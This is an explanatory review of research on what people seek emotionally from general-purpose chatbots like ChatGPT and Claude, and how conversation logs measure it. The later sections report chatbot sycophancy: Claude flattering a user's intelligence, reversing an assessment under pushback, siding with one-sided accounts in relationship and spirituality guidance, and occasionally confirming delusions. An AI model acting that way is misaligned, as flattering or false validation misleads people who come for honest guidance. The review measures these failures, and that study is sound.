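# What People Seek Emotionally from General-Purpose Chatbots, and How It Is Measured from Conversation Logs

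## What counts as emotional use of a chatbot, and what is a conversation log?

Emotional use of a chatbot means turning to one out of an emotional or psychological need. For example, someone might ask how to make up with a partner after a quarrel, describe what is wrong when they cannot sleep, or ask whether life has a point. People use apps built for this purpose, but they also use ChatGPT and Claude, which most people know as tools for writing, coding and looking things up. Researchers study emotional use largely through conversation logs, the stored text of what a user and a chatbot wrote to each other. The big companies hold millions of these logs, and researchers usually identify the emotional ones with a program rather than by reading them. Published estimates of how common emotional use is differ widely, partly because studies differ in what they call emotional and in whether they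 count messages, conversations or people.

### General-purpose chatbots, companions and therapy apps

Today's chatbots run on large language models. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. The model first learns to predict the next word over an enormous body of text, and developers then train it to give good replies. Neither stage ties the chatbot to one subject, so each message a user sends can be about anything. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, classes ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini as general-purpose tools, meant for work, education and entertainment.

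Companion apps start by setting up a relationship. On Replika, one of the best known, the user designs and names an avatar and chooses whether it will be a friend or a romantic partner. Mental health chatbots usually follow a structure, such as a guided coping strategy or an exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy, as Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) point out in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*. According to research reviewed in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), users have found the older, rule-based ones rigid and impersonal. That may be one reason people take their troubles to general-purpose chatbots, which were not designed for emotional support.

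People's uses of general-purpose and companion chatbots overlap. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika, and interviewed 30 people. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some used ChatGPT as a confidant. Everyone in the survey had spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot for at least a month, so the study shows overlap among heavy users but not how far it extends to other users.

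Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, compared the code of open-source companions and open-source assistants. Both had much the same features: a stored memory, a timer that activates the model while the user is away, and a way for the program to message the user first. The companions more often used these features to store the model's inferences about the relationship, or to send a message for no reason beyond the relationship. Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions using general-purpose models, and nine described the result as a romantic partner.

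The law does not clearly separate companion chatbots from general-purpose ones either. California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, defines a companion chatbot as one that can give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs, and sustain a relationship over many interactions. ChatGPT can arguably do all of that, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* predicts continuing uncertainty about whether the law covers general-purpose systems. It is simpler to classify a chatbot by the purpose its maker offers it for. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) does this. It examines five apps whose makers sell them as companions and excludes ChatGPT, though it acknowledges that people use ChatGPT for companionship too. By this convention, a person who treats Claude as a boyfriend is making emotional use of a general-purpose chatbot.

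The maker's intentions still affect what appears in the logs. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude to discourage romantic roleplay. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) warns that usage patterns may be very different on platforms built for companionship or therapy.

People confided in machines long before any of these products existed. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) described a program he had written at MIT that picked out a key word in the user's sentence, split the sentence using a rule for that word, and built a reply from the pieces. In its best-known form, it imitated a psychotherapist. IEEE Spectrum recounts that students and colleagues told it about problems in their lives and relationships, and still felt a sense of intimacy after Weizenbaum explained that the program understood nothing. His secretary, who had watched him write it, asked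 him to leave the room while she typed. Berry and Ciston (2024), who searched the archives, accept that she used the program. They caution that later writers have confused her with the "young lady" in Weizenbaum's most famous printed dialogue, and that surviving drafts suggest somebody tidied up the dialogue before publication.

### What a log holds and what it lacks

A modern chatbot service stores each message as it arrives. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues had 300 people request their ChatGPT histories under the EU's data protection law and share them with the researchers. The files contain the text of both sides, an identifier and creation time for each message, the name of the model in use, and another identifier that links messages in the same thread. Karnam and colleagues call a user's message plus the reply a turn, and a set of turns a conversation.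 In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of publicly shared chats, however, the message and the reply count as two separate turns.

A conversation in this sense is a thread in an app, which people can return to days or weeks later. In the histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, the average conversation had only six turns but spanned 16.6 hours. A minority of very long-running threads must raise the average duration.

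Researchers need an account identifier to tell whether two conversations come from the same person. Companies have one for every logged-in user, and Phang and colleagues used OpenAI's to follow heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. Outside researchers often have to use a substitute. WildChat, a public collection of chats from a free service whose users agreed to share them, provides only a scrambled version of each user's internet address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) treats each address as a user, after discarding those that look like shared networks because they appear in more than three countries, states or languages, or have more than 161 conversations. It still advises caution about any finding on individual users. ChatGPT's shared links provide even less identifying information, since they are anonymous by default, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled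 tasks in ChatGPT*.

A log does not record what the user felt, and inferring it from the text works poorly, judging by an experiment on social media posts in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). In it, 123 people submitted 729 of their own posts and marked which of 27 emotions, if any, each post expressed. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Averaged over the emotions, the models identified half of the cases the writers had marked, and only 38% of the labels they assigned matched the writers'. Human readers of the writer's own age group, gender and race identified 29% of the cases, with the same 38% of labels matching. Someone asking a chatbot for help may well spell out more than someone writing a post for an audience. Even so, a label such as "sad" on a chat message describes its wording. Phang and colleagues had to run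 their classifiers (programs that assign a label to a message or conversation) on transcripts of spoken conversations, which also leave out the voice.

A log also leaves out whatever happens after the conversation ends. If someone drafts a letter to an estranged brother with a chatbot's help, the log doesn't show whether they sent it or how he replied. Anthropic found that users' wording tends to become slightly more positive during a conversation, but did not interpret this as an emotional benefit. People may state their problem at the start and discuss it in more neutral terms later.

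Material from outside the conversation can also shape a reply. With memory switched on, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes about the user, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A saved note can remain after the chat it came from is gone. Users can also write standing instructions that apply to every chat. People who open a shared link cannot see the memory sources or, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, those instructions. If ChatGPT answers "hi" with a question about the user's sister, an outside reader cannot tell whether the user has spent ten earlier evenings talking about her.

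Some conversations never reach the researcher. For their main sample, Chatterji and colleagues left out deleted conversations, logged-out users, people who gave their age as under 18, banned or deactivated accounts, and everyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages. Most of these exclusions have clear privacy reasons, but someone who confides something shameful and later deletes it has removed the kind of emotional conversation being studied, and the remaining logs cannot show how often that happens.

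### Messages, conversations and users

A study's unit of analysis is what it counts. An invented user, Mara, has ten conversations with a chatbot in one week. In nine of them she sends two messages each, about things like a recipe, a spreadsheet formula or a museum's opening hours. In the tenth she sends twelve messages. Three ask about trains to her sister's town, and nine are about a quarrel with her sister and how alone it has left her feeling. Four of Mara's colleagues use the same chatbot that week, only for work.

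| Unit of analysis | What goes into the count | Emotional | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | The 30 messages Mara sent | 9 | 30% |
| Conversations | Mara's 10 conversations | 1 | 10% |
| Users | Mara and her four colleagues | 1 | 20% |

Every figure in the table is correct, but they depend on different things. If Mara had written thirty messages about the quarrel instead of nine, the message share would have risen to 59% and the other shares would have stayed the same. The share of users depends on the length of the study window. If Mara has a night like this about once a month, a one-week count has roughly a one-in-four chance of including her, and a three-month count almost certainly would. A longer window can only add people to the "at least once" column, but it can raise or lower the share of messages or conversations.

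Researchers also have to choose how to combine message labels into labels for conversations and scores for users. In the basic version of their method, Phang and colleagues label each message, mark a conversation if any message in it qualifies, and score each user by the proportion of their conversations that are marked. Mara would score 10%, whereas a yes-or-no count would just record her as an emotional user. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that the any-message rule makes false positives more likely in long conversations, since every extra message is another chance for a mistake.

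Sampling matters in a similar way. Chatterji and colleagues drew one sample that weighted people by how much they wrote, and another with at most six messages from each person. Mara's thirty messages would give her far more influence in the first sample than in the second.

### Why "emotional" is hard to define

The table classifies nine of Mara's messages as emotional without explaining why. Four invented examples show why many real messages are harder to classify.

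A message that appears to ask for comfort may not come from someone who needs it. A novelist trying out a scene, or a journalist testing how the chatbot responds to distress, could also write, "I can't stop crying, please just talk to me for a bit." Without the surrounding messages, a reader can judge only by how sincere the writer seems.

The question "Should I leave my job?" doesn't mention any feeling. The person asking may be comparing two salaries, or may dread every morning and have told nobody. For many people both are probably true, and they may not know which matters more.

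The third user pastes in a text message to a partner, "I don't think we should see each other any more", and asks the chatbot to make it kinder. The task is editing, as it would be for a business email, but the occasion is the end of a relationship. The user wants better wording and perhaps nothing else, though some people also hope to hear that they are doing the right thing. The user might even be editing the message for a friend.

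A user who types "Write a sad poem about an empty house" is asking for emotional content, but may not have an emotional reason for asking. The poem could be for homework, a song lyric or a greeting card. The user could also be someone who cleared out their mother's house last week and would never tell a chatbot about it.

Which of these messages count as emotional use depends on whether the definition relies on wording, subject, task or need. A rule based on feeling words includes the poem and misses the question about the job. A rule based on subject includes the break-up text, no matter whose it is, while a rule based on task counts that text as editing. The term "emotional use" refers to the need behind a message, which a log does not contain. Any working definition therefore uses something visible as a proxy, and reasonable people will choose different ones. When Anthropic had people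 check its own categories, they struggled to sort conversations cleanly.

Two studies can also use the same word for different sets of conversations, or different words for much the same set. *Playing Games with My Heart* uses "AI companionship" as an umbrella term that includes seeking personal advice, while Huang and colleagues count religious and existential reflection as emotional support.

### Where the evidence comes from

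Researchers draw on four kinds of evidence. Company-held logs cover by far the most people and can link each person's conversations, but outsiders cannot inspect them and depend on what the company chooses to analyse and publish. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes the main collections of publicly shared chats. Anyone can use these, but the people in them chose to publish a conversation or knew that the service would release it, and may have written differently as a result. Donated chats, such as the histories that Karnam and colleagues gathered, follow consenting individuals through years of ordinary use, but the samples are small and include only people willing to share their histories. Only surveys let researchers ask people how they felt and what happened next, but the answers reflect how people see themselves and tend to understate what they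 would be embarrassed to admit.

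## What kinds of advice, support and company do people ask for?

Most people who bring a personal matter to a general-purpose chatbot want help dealing with it. They ask about a partner, a colleague or their next career move, and far fewer ask the chatbot to be a friend or a lover. Most of the evidence on what people ask for comes from company logs, mainly Anthropic's, but researchers have had to ask people why they choose a chatbot.

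### Mostly advice, rarely companionship

For its 2025 study, Anthropic took a random sample of about 4.5 million conversations that people had with Claude on free and Pro accounts over thirteen days in April 2025. A classifier removed requests for content, such as blog posts and stories, and then picked out the affective conversations. There were 131,484 of these, or 2.9% of the sample. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) defines the six categories the study ended up with:

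- Interpersonal advice is guidance on relationships, communication and social skills. People often asked for it at a turning point, such as a career change or trouble in a romance.
- Coaching is help with personal growth for someone who isn't presenting a disorder. Topics ran from job-search strategy to the nature of consciousness. Some people wanted dangerous weight-loss advice, which Claude frequently resisted.
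- Psychotherapy or counselling is help in coping with painful emotions, habits of thought or life problems. People brought anxiety, chronic symptoms and stress at work.
- Companionship means seeking friendship, relief from loneliness or a mutual bond with the chatbot. These users wrote about persistent loneliness, existential dread and difficulty in forming connections.
- Romantic roleplay acts out affection, for example by pretending to date.
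- Sexual roleplay describes sexual acts or fantasies in detail.

Interpersonal advice and coaching accounted for most of the affective conversations. Companionship and both kinds of roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, or under a fifth of the affective ones. Roleplay alone made up less than 0.1% of all conversations, too few for Anthropic to analyse their topics. Claude is trained against such roleplay, so that figure is a poor guide to how many people would like it.

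Some people in the counselling category were not seeking help for themselves. Anthropic found users drafting assessment materials and clinical documentation, and took this as a sign that mental health professionals use Claude for their work. The classifier's instructions excluded conversations *about* counselling, such as writing case summaries, so at least some of these conversations may be misclassified.

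A conversation could belong to several categories. Anthropic gives the example of someone in a difficult situation at work, who might ask in one conversation how to get on with a colleague, how to advance and what to do about burnout. In every category except sexual roleplay, including companionship, most conversations also counted as personal advice.

Anthropic's definition of the advice category begins "Providing guidance", which describes what the chatbot does rather than what the user asked for. Chatbots tend to offer suggestions, so someone who only wanted to complain about their sister could be counted as seeking advice if the chatbot gave them tips for handling her. The count may therefore overstate how many people came for advice. It may also leave out some who did, because Anthropic thinks that one group of conversations classified as companionship, about challenges in romantic relationships,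 may have been interpersonal advice.

To check what the six categories missed, Anthropic had Claude judge whether each of 116,015 conversations was emotionally significant to the user. The categories covered 86% of the conversations Claude judged significant. The other 14% often involved medical information, dream interpretation or poetry analysis. Anthropic deliberately excludes these as requests for information, though some people asking about a symptom must have been frightened.

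### How a request turns into something else

Anthropic found that in longer conversations, coaching or counselling occasionally turned into companionship, even though the user had not come for that. It does not report how often this happened.

Anthropic also looked at conversations with more than 50 user messages, which were uncommon. People used them to work through psychological trauma and conflicts at work, discuss whether AI is conscious, and collaborate on creative projects. Anthropic suggests that people go deeper when they have enough time and context. But people with a trauma to discuss may just write more. Both explanations fit the logs, and telling them apart would require following the same people as their conversations grow.

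Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that the shift often starts earlier, with an ordinary task. A worker who wants help with a tense email starts complaining about the colleague who will receive it. Someone drafting an apology to a partner admits to feeling guilty. A patient preparing questions for a doctor reveals how anxious they are. The chatbot responds with sympathy, which encourages the user to say more. Shi and colleagues compare this to a friendship at work, where two people collaborate first and confide in each other later.

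Vera, a 44-year-old woman from Massachusetts, told Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends*, that she "didn't go in to set up an AI companion". She began using AI in 2023 for small jobs, such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025, she and a customised version of Claude, which she calls Theodore, had declared their love for each other.

Shi and colleagues rely partly on an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not set out to find one. The analysis is good evidence that people can find companionship by accident, but it can't show how likely that is, because the many people who only got help with a task such as writing an email have no reason to join the community.

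They also report an experiment, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among participants assigned personal topics, preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3%, and preference for talking to an AI rose by 11.6%. Participants who could talk about anything shifted in the same direction, by 5.4% and 9.5%, while those assigned impersonal topics barely changed. The results suggest that confiding in a chatbot makes people more willing to do it again, judging by their stated preferences. They are weaker evidence of how people come to confide in the first place, because the researchers chose the topic for two of the three groups.

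### What people ask Claude to help them decide

A year after its first study, Anthropic looked for a different kind of request, in which people ask what they specifically should do in their own lives. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, or about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier then picked out questions such as "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?" and excluded requests for general information or opinions. This left 37,657 conversations, roughly 6% of the 639,000.

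Anthropic sorted each conversation into one of nine domains by its most prominent topic. Health and wellness was the most common (27%), followed by professional and career questions (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). Most of the remaining quarter concerned personal development, law, parenting, ethics or spirituality.

Relationships make up a smaller share here than interpersonal advice did in the 2025 study, but the two studies selected different conversations. The earlier study kept exchanges in which the user seemed to have an emotional or psychological need, whereas this one kept personal decisions of any kind, including questions about medication doses and credit card debt. Personal guidance therefore only partly overlaps with emotional use. It would include a choice between two savings accounts but exclude grief expressed without a request for advice.

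Relationships seem to make up a larger share of advice conversations on ChatGPT than in Anthropic's figures. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, summarises a New York Times report on a document that an OpenAI employee shared with the newspaper. According to the document, which OpenAI has not released, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. However, "life advice" may not include everything that Anthropic calls guidance. Without health, career and finance, relationships would make up a third of Anthropic's figures, so much of the gap could come from the difference in definitions.

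In relationship conversations, one person asked Claude whether their text messages sounded anxious and clingy, and others wanted it to find romantic intent in ordinary friendly behaviour. Users challenged Claude's answer in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in the other domains, sometimes by adding a lot of one-sided detail. Some presumably knew facts that Claude didn't. Others may have been hoping for a particular answer, and they had a fair chance of getting it, since Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of relationship conversations.

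In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned that they had also sought support from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. This is a minimum, because people have no particular reason to tell Claude whom else they have asked. Some users said they were asking an AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, but Anthropic does not report how many.

### Why people confide in a chatbot

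Three studies that asked users about their reasons differ a good deal in whom they reached.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, surveyed 270 adults in April 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All had used ChatGPT for emotional or mental health support more than once or twice. They came from 29 countries, over a third of them from South Africa, and about a quarter had a mental health diagnosis. Each described a specific occasion in their own words, and trainee counselling psychologists grouped the answers into themes.

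Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* is far larger and less focused. During one week in December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 70 languages about their hopes and fears for AI, and Claude then classified the answers.

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, studied people with more serious difficulties. They read Reddit posts about AI and mental distress, turned the recurring themes into a questionnaire, and gave it to 202 American adults. All of them had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had a recent mental health concern, such as suicidal thoughts or treatment for a diagnosed condition.

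The most common reason in this last group was consideration for other people. When Varadarajan and colleagues offered a list of reasons, 62.4% selected not wanting to burden or worry someone. Only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so at least a fifth of the sample had someone they trusted but still didn't want to burden or worry others. Luo and colleagues heard a similar reason from a 29-year-old woman who felt guilty about how often she had discussed her breakup with her friends. Huang and colleagues, who analysed 5,370 Reddit posts, quote a user who turned to ChatGPT and the companion app Character.AI to avoid burdening friends. Several of the forums in that study are devoted to companion apps, but ChatGPT users in the other studies also had this motive.

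Fear of judgement, a closely related reason, was the second most common in the American survey. A fifth of respondents also feared what might happen if they told a professional. Some feared practical consequences. One woman worried that nobody would look after her husband, who has Alzheimer's disease, if a hospital admitted her.

Some people need help at hours when no one else can give it. A man in Argentina told Anthropic's interviewer that he had used AI at 3 a.m., when his wife was asleep and his psychologist was unavailable, to get through the time before his medication worked. Users also praised AI's patience, availability and lack of judgement when they talked about learning, because they could ask a basic question for the fourth time without embarrassment. General-purpose chatbots can have these qualities without being designed for emotional support.

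In the American survey, 49.0% of respondents gave an interpersonal reason as their most important one for using a chatbot, while 18.8% named cost or access. Overall, 30.7% said they could not afford professional support and 29.2% said they could not get it soon enough. However, 71.3% were already in therapy, taking psychiatric medication, or both. People already receiving care are less likely to use a chatbot because they can't get care, so the ranking could easily be different among people without it.

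Varadarajan and colleagues also asked what makes a good reply. Out of seven qualities, respondents rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations highest (4.46 on a five-point scale) and emotional warmth lowest (3.99). The gap was modest, so they still wanted warmth. They may also have been describing what they think they ought to want. In Anthropic's study, users disputed what Claude told them most often in conversations about relationships, which suggests that people can welcome honesty less when they receive it, although the two studies looked at different people.

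### A decision, a listener or company

People who want help with a decision expect to act on the answer. People who want to be heard may have no question, or may ask one mainly to find out whether their feelings make sense. People who want company value the conversation itself and might come back the next day with nothing in particular to discuss.

The published categories do not separate these wants well. Anthropic's six do not include being heard, which could count as counselling, companionship or, if the chatbot offers suggestions, advice. Luo and colleagues give personal decisions their own theme but combine companionship with having an outlet for feelings. Yet users can distinguish companionship from such an outlet. Huang and colleagues quote one Reddit poster who had cried to an AI character and wanted "a space to vent and be heard", and another who, to avoid feeling alone, imagined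 the bots finding them in the middle of something difficult.

The difference is clearest when a chatbot answers a request the person did not make. Some participants in the study by Luo and colleagues described ChatGPT as cold because it told them to seek medical help, though the suggestion may well have been sensible. The same person can also want different things at different times. In the American survey, 60.9% often used a chatbot to make sense of a particular event, 56.9% to get through intense distress and 52.0% as a regular outlet for continuing worries. These shares add up to well over 100%, so many respondents must have often used a chatbot for at least two of these purposes.

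Romantic company is also a rare wish in interviews. Of the people Anthropic interviewed, 13.7% most wanted AI to help them grow or improve their wellbeing, and 5% of that group, or about 0.7% of all interviewees, wanted a romantic connection with AI. Claude's tendency to avoid romantic roleplay affects this figure less than it affects the logs, because interviewees could talk about any AI product, though all of them had chosen to use Claude.

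The table below summarizes requests that these studies and news reports describe. It lists practical help separately because many users have already decided what to do or only want to know how to do it.

| Main want | What the user writes | What they seem to want | Where it is documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision | Asks whether to take a job or move halfway across the world | A view on what to do next | Anthropic, 2026 guidance study |
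| A decision | Explains a life-changing personal dilemma | An outsider's opinion | Luo and colleagues |
| A decision | Asks whether their text messages sound clingy | A verdict, perhaps a reassuring one | Anthropic, 2026 guidance study |
| Practical help | Asks what a date's message means, or for a better dating profile | Insight into the other person, or better wording | Faisal |
| Practical help | Asks for ways to calm down when anxious | A technique to try | Luo and colleagues |
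| Practical help, then to be heard | Asks for help with a tense email, then complains about the colleague | Wording first, sympathy later | Shi and colleagues |
| To be heard | Vents about things going wrong in life | Validation without burdening anyone | Luo and colleagues |
| To be heard | Asks whether they are overreacting | Confirmation that their feelings are reasonable | Luo and colleagues |
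| To be heard | Writes about longing and guilt after a mother's death | A patient listener | Anthropic, 2025 interviews |
| Company | Writes about persistent loneliness and trouble forming connections | Friendship, or relief from being alone | Anthropic, 2025 log study |
| Company | Exchanges declarations of love with a customised Claude | A romantic partner | Tait |

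## What do people ask about themselves, their worth and the meaning of life?

Some people ask chatbots what kind of person they are, whether they are normal, or what their life is for. These requests often overlap. For example, someone who asks what a dream about their late father means may want an interpretation, but may also hope to hear that he would have been proud of them, or be thinking about their own death. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft has a category for such conversations, so the evidence is spread across several other categories.

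### Questions about one's own character

A person looking for self-reflection tells the chatbot about themselves and asks what this reveals about them. They might write, "Going by everything I've told you, what are my blind spots?" or "I keep dreaming that I've missed an exam. What does that say about me?"

Anthropic's 2026 guidance study reports Claude's answers to two such requests. The person who had asked whether their texts were clingy disputed the answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then changed it. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 replied that the texts were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Another person wanted Claude to validate their writing and eventually asked it to estimate their intelligence from the writing. Sonnet 4.6 flattered them excessively. Mythos Preview, another newer model, declined because it had too little information to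 judge.

The request about intelligence grew out of a conversation about writing. A classifier that gives each conversation a single topic could easily label the whole conversation as writing, even if the user cared most about that final request.

*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's study of its general-purpose chatbot, Copilot, has a similar problem. Its topic closest to self-reflection, "Personal Growth and Wellness", covers mental health, self-improvement and self-help together, so it would include both a plan for getting up earlier and the question "Why do I ruin every relationship?" The study took a random sample of 37.5 million conversations from January to September 2025, excluding business and school accounts, and used classifiers to give each one a topic and an intent, meaning the task the user wanted done. "Personal Growth and Wellness" reached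 the top ten topics on desktop computers in June and rose in the days before Valentine's Day.

### Asking to be told one is right, normal or good enough

People who want affirmation often phrase the request as a question. They might ask, "Am I overreacting?", "Is it normal that I don't miss my mother?" or "I'm 34 and still renting. Have I failed?" Some describe what they did and wait for a reaction.

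The most detailed log evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Among users who relied on Claude to judge right and wrong, nearly all asked directly for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong" and "did I handle it correctly". The verdicts were most often about another person in the user's life. Many were about the user's own behaviour or whether a couple were compatible, and fewer were about the user's worth as a person.

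A judgement about someone else can still affirm the user. If Claude calls a former partner "toxic", the user may hear that they were right to leave. Sharma and colleagues drew these patterns from conversations that their classifiers had already flagged as worrying, so the patterns show how people ask for affirmation but not how many do. Copilot's data doesn't show how many either, because Microsoft's definition of advice, the second most common intent, also includes feedback, emotional support and brainstorming.

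### Dread, faith and purpose

Existential questions range from abstract to urgent. Someone might ask, "What's the point of a career if we all die?", "I've stopped believing and can't tell my family. What now?" or "Are you conscious, and how would you know?" In Anthropic's 2025 study, such questions appeared in both coaching and companionship conversations.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues ranked the topics in Copilot's logs by how common they were at each hour. "Religion and Philosophy" rose in the ranking during the night and stayed higher until dawn. The researchers suggest that people turn to life's big questions late at night, or ask a chatbot because nobody else is awake.

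But the published figures are ranks, and a topic can rise in rank without anyone asking about it more. Suppose people start 40 conversations about religion and philosophy between 3 and 4 p.m. and another 40 between 3 and 4 a.m., while conversations about work fall from 500 to 20. Religion and philosophy would then outrank work at night without any increase in conversations about it. The people awake at night may also differ from daytime users, and the topic would include a student getting help with an essay on Kant. The ranks do show that these subjects are more prominent at night relative to others, which fits the idea of sleepless people wondering about their lives but is far from proving it.

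Questions about death are even harder to count because neither Copilot's topics nor Anthropic's guidance domains include death as a category. A question about dying could appear under religion, health or family.

Many questions with a spiritual side do not mention religion. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) searched the public WildChat collection for personal questions where religion might be relevant but the user had not mentioned it, including requests for advice about guilt, forgiveness, purpose and suffering. A search for words like "God" or "prayer" would miss someone asking how to live with having abandoned a friend.

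A specialised service has the opposite problem, since nearly everything its users ask is religious. *Ansari* (2026) describes an Islamic assistant that had handled more than 140,000 conversations by March 2026. Its team sorted a random sample of 10,000 by hand. The support category, which covered grief, anxiety and life crises, accounted for only a small share. Other categories included understanding scripture, rules of religious practice, and preparing sermons or lessons. Someone who asks whether they can make up years of missed prayers may be deeply troubled, but their question would probably count as one about practice.

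Reddit posts show more clearly what people hope to get. Huang and colleagues describe a Buddhist with no suitable teacher nearby who saw no harm in asking an AI to translate the Heart Sutra, a short Buddhist scripture. A Christian went to ChatGPT for faith-based guidance when prayers about anxiety or relationships seemed to go unanswered. It helped, but they worried that they were starting to turn to ChatGPT more than to God. Most of the Muslim and Christian posters were sceptical of chatbots as sources on religion, and one complained that ChatGPT invents quotations and references on Islamic law.

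People who welcome a chatbot's help may still want to do the reflecting themselves. In a diary study reported in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026), one participant preferred a Bible app that asked him reflective questions over having ChatGPT write his prayers.

Someone considering a change of faith may get more encouragement in one direction than in another. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) compares how models answer such people. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, suggested to an agnostic interested in Sikhism that the religion "might be a good fit". It advised a Sikh interested in evangelical Protestantism to reflect on what appealed to them and how the two traditions compared. Both answers are polite, and a user who saw only one couldn't notice the difference.

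### Do people who seek affirmation get it?

How often Claude is sycophantic when giving guidance depends heavily on the subject. For its 2026 guidance study, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade conversations on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. By this measure, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

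In relationship conversations, Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. These conversations made up 12% of all guidance conversations, and 25% of them were sycophantic, so they account for about a third of all sycophantic guidance conversations. The rate across the other domains combined works out to around 7%. Anthropic focused its retraining on relationships because they had the largest number of sycophantic conversations, although the rate was higher for spirituality.

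The spirituality figure is harder to interpret because Anthropic gives no examples. In some of these conversations, Claude may have endorsed a user's belief that they were a prophet. In others, it may have gone along with someone's feeling that a dead grandmother was watching over them, which many people would consider ordinary tact. A grader that checks for frankness and willingness to push back could count both.

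Users push back more often in relationship conversations (21%) than in others (15%), and this also seems to make Claude more sycophantic. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where they did not. Anthropic attributes this to Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic, which makes it hard for Claude to stay neutral when a user tells one side of a story and then pushes back.

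But more frequent objections explain little of the gap between relationships and other subjects. If objections raise the rate from 9% to 18%, their presence in 6 more conversations in every 100 would add only about half a percentage point. Either objections have a much stronger effect in conversations about relationships, or something else about those conversations, such as the one-sided account, makes Claude more likely to agree from the start.

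Anthropic used its findings to train Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, its newest models at the time. It identified the kinds of user pushback that tended to make Claude sycophantic, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and created artificial conversations about relationships that included them. Claude wrote two replies to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed the principles Anthropic has written for the model.

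Anthropic tested the result on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, where earlier models had been sycophantic. The new model received part of each conversation as though it had written the earlier replies. This makes the test harder because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and its rate was also lower for guidance overall.

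Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of this improvement came from the new training data, because many other things change between models and it had no version trained without the data for comparison. The choice of conversations might also favour the newer models, if some were included because Opus 4.6 had failed in them.

Like Claude, other chatbots agree too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models from several companies and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did. The human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, who may be blunter than a friend would be. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but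 the models, on average, said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

### When users hand their judgement to the chatbot

Sharma and colleagues asked whether a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Logs rarely show what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these outcomes. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales.

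| Scale | What could go wrong | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user forms false beliefs | Claude validates a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information |
| Value judgement distortion | Claude's values replace the user's | The user regularly asks for moral verdicts, such as whether they are a good person | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude |
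| Action distortion | The user acts against their own values | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

Severe cases were rare. The most common was reality distortion, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Each of the other two occurred in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe ratings on any scale were much more frequent in personal conversations, at about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and about 5% for health and wellness, compared with less than 1% for software development.

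These rates are not comparable with the 9% for sycophancy, which covers only people asking for personal guidance and could count even mild flattery. The 0.076% is a share of all Claude conversations, most of which offer little opportunity for delusion.

The ratings are also approximate. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A conversation that a person rated mild and Claude rated moderate would still count as agreement.

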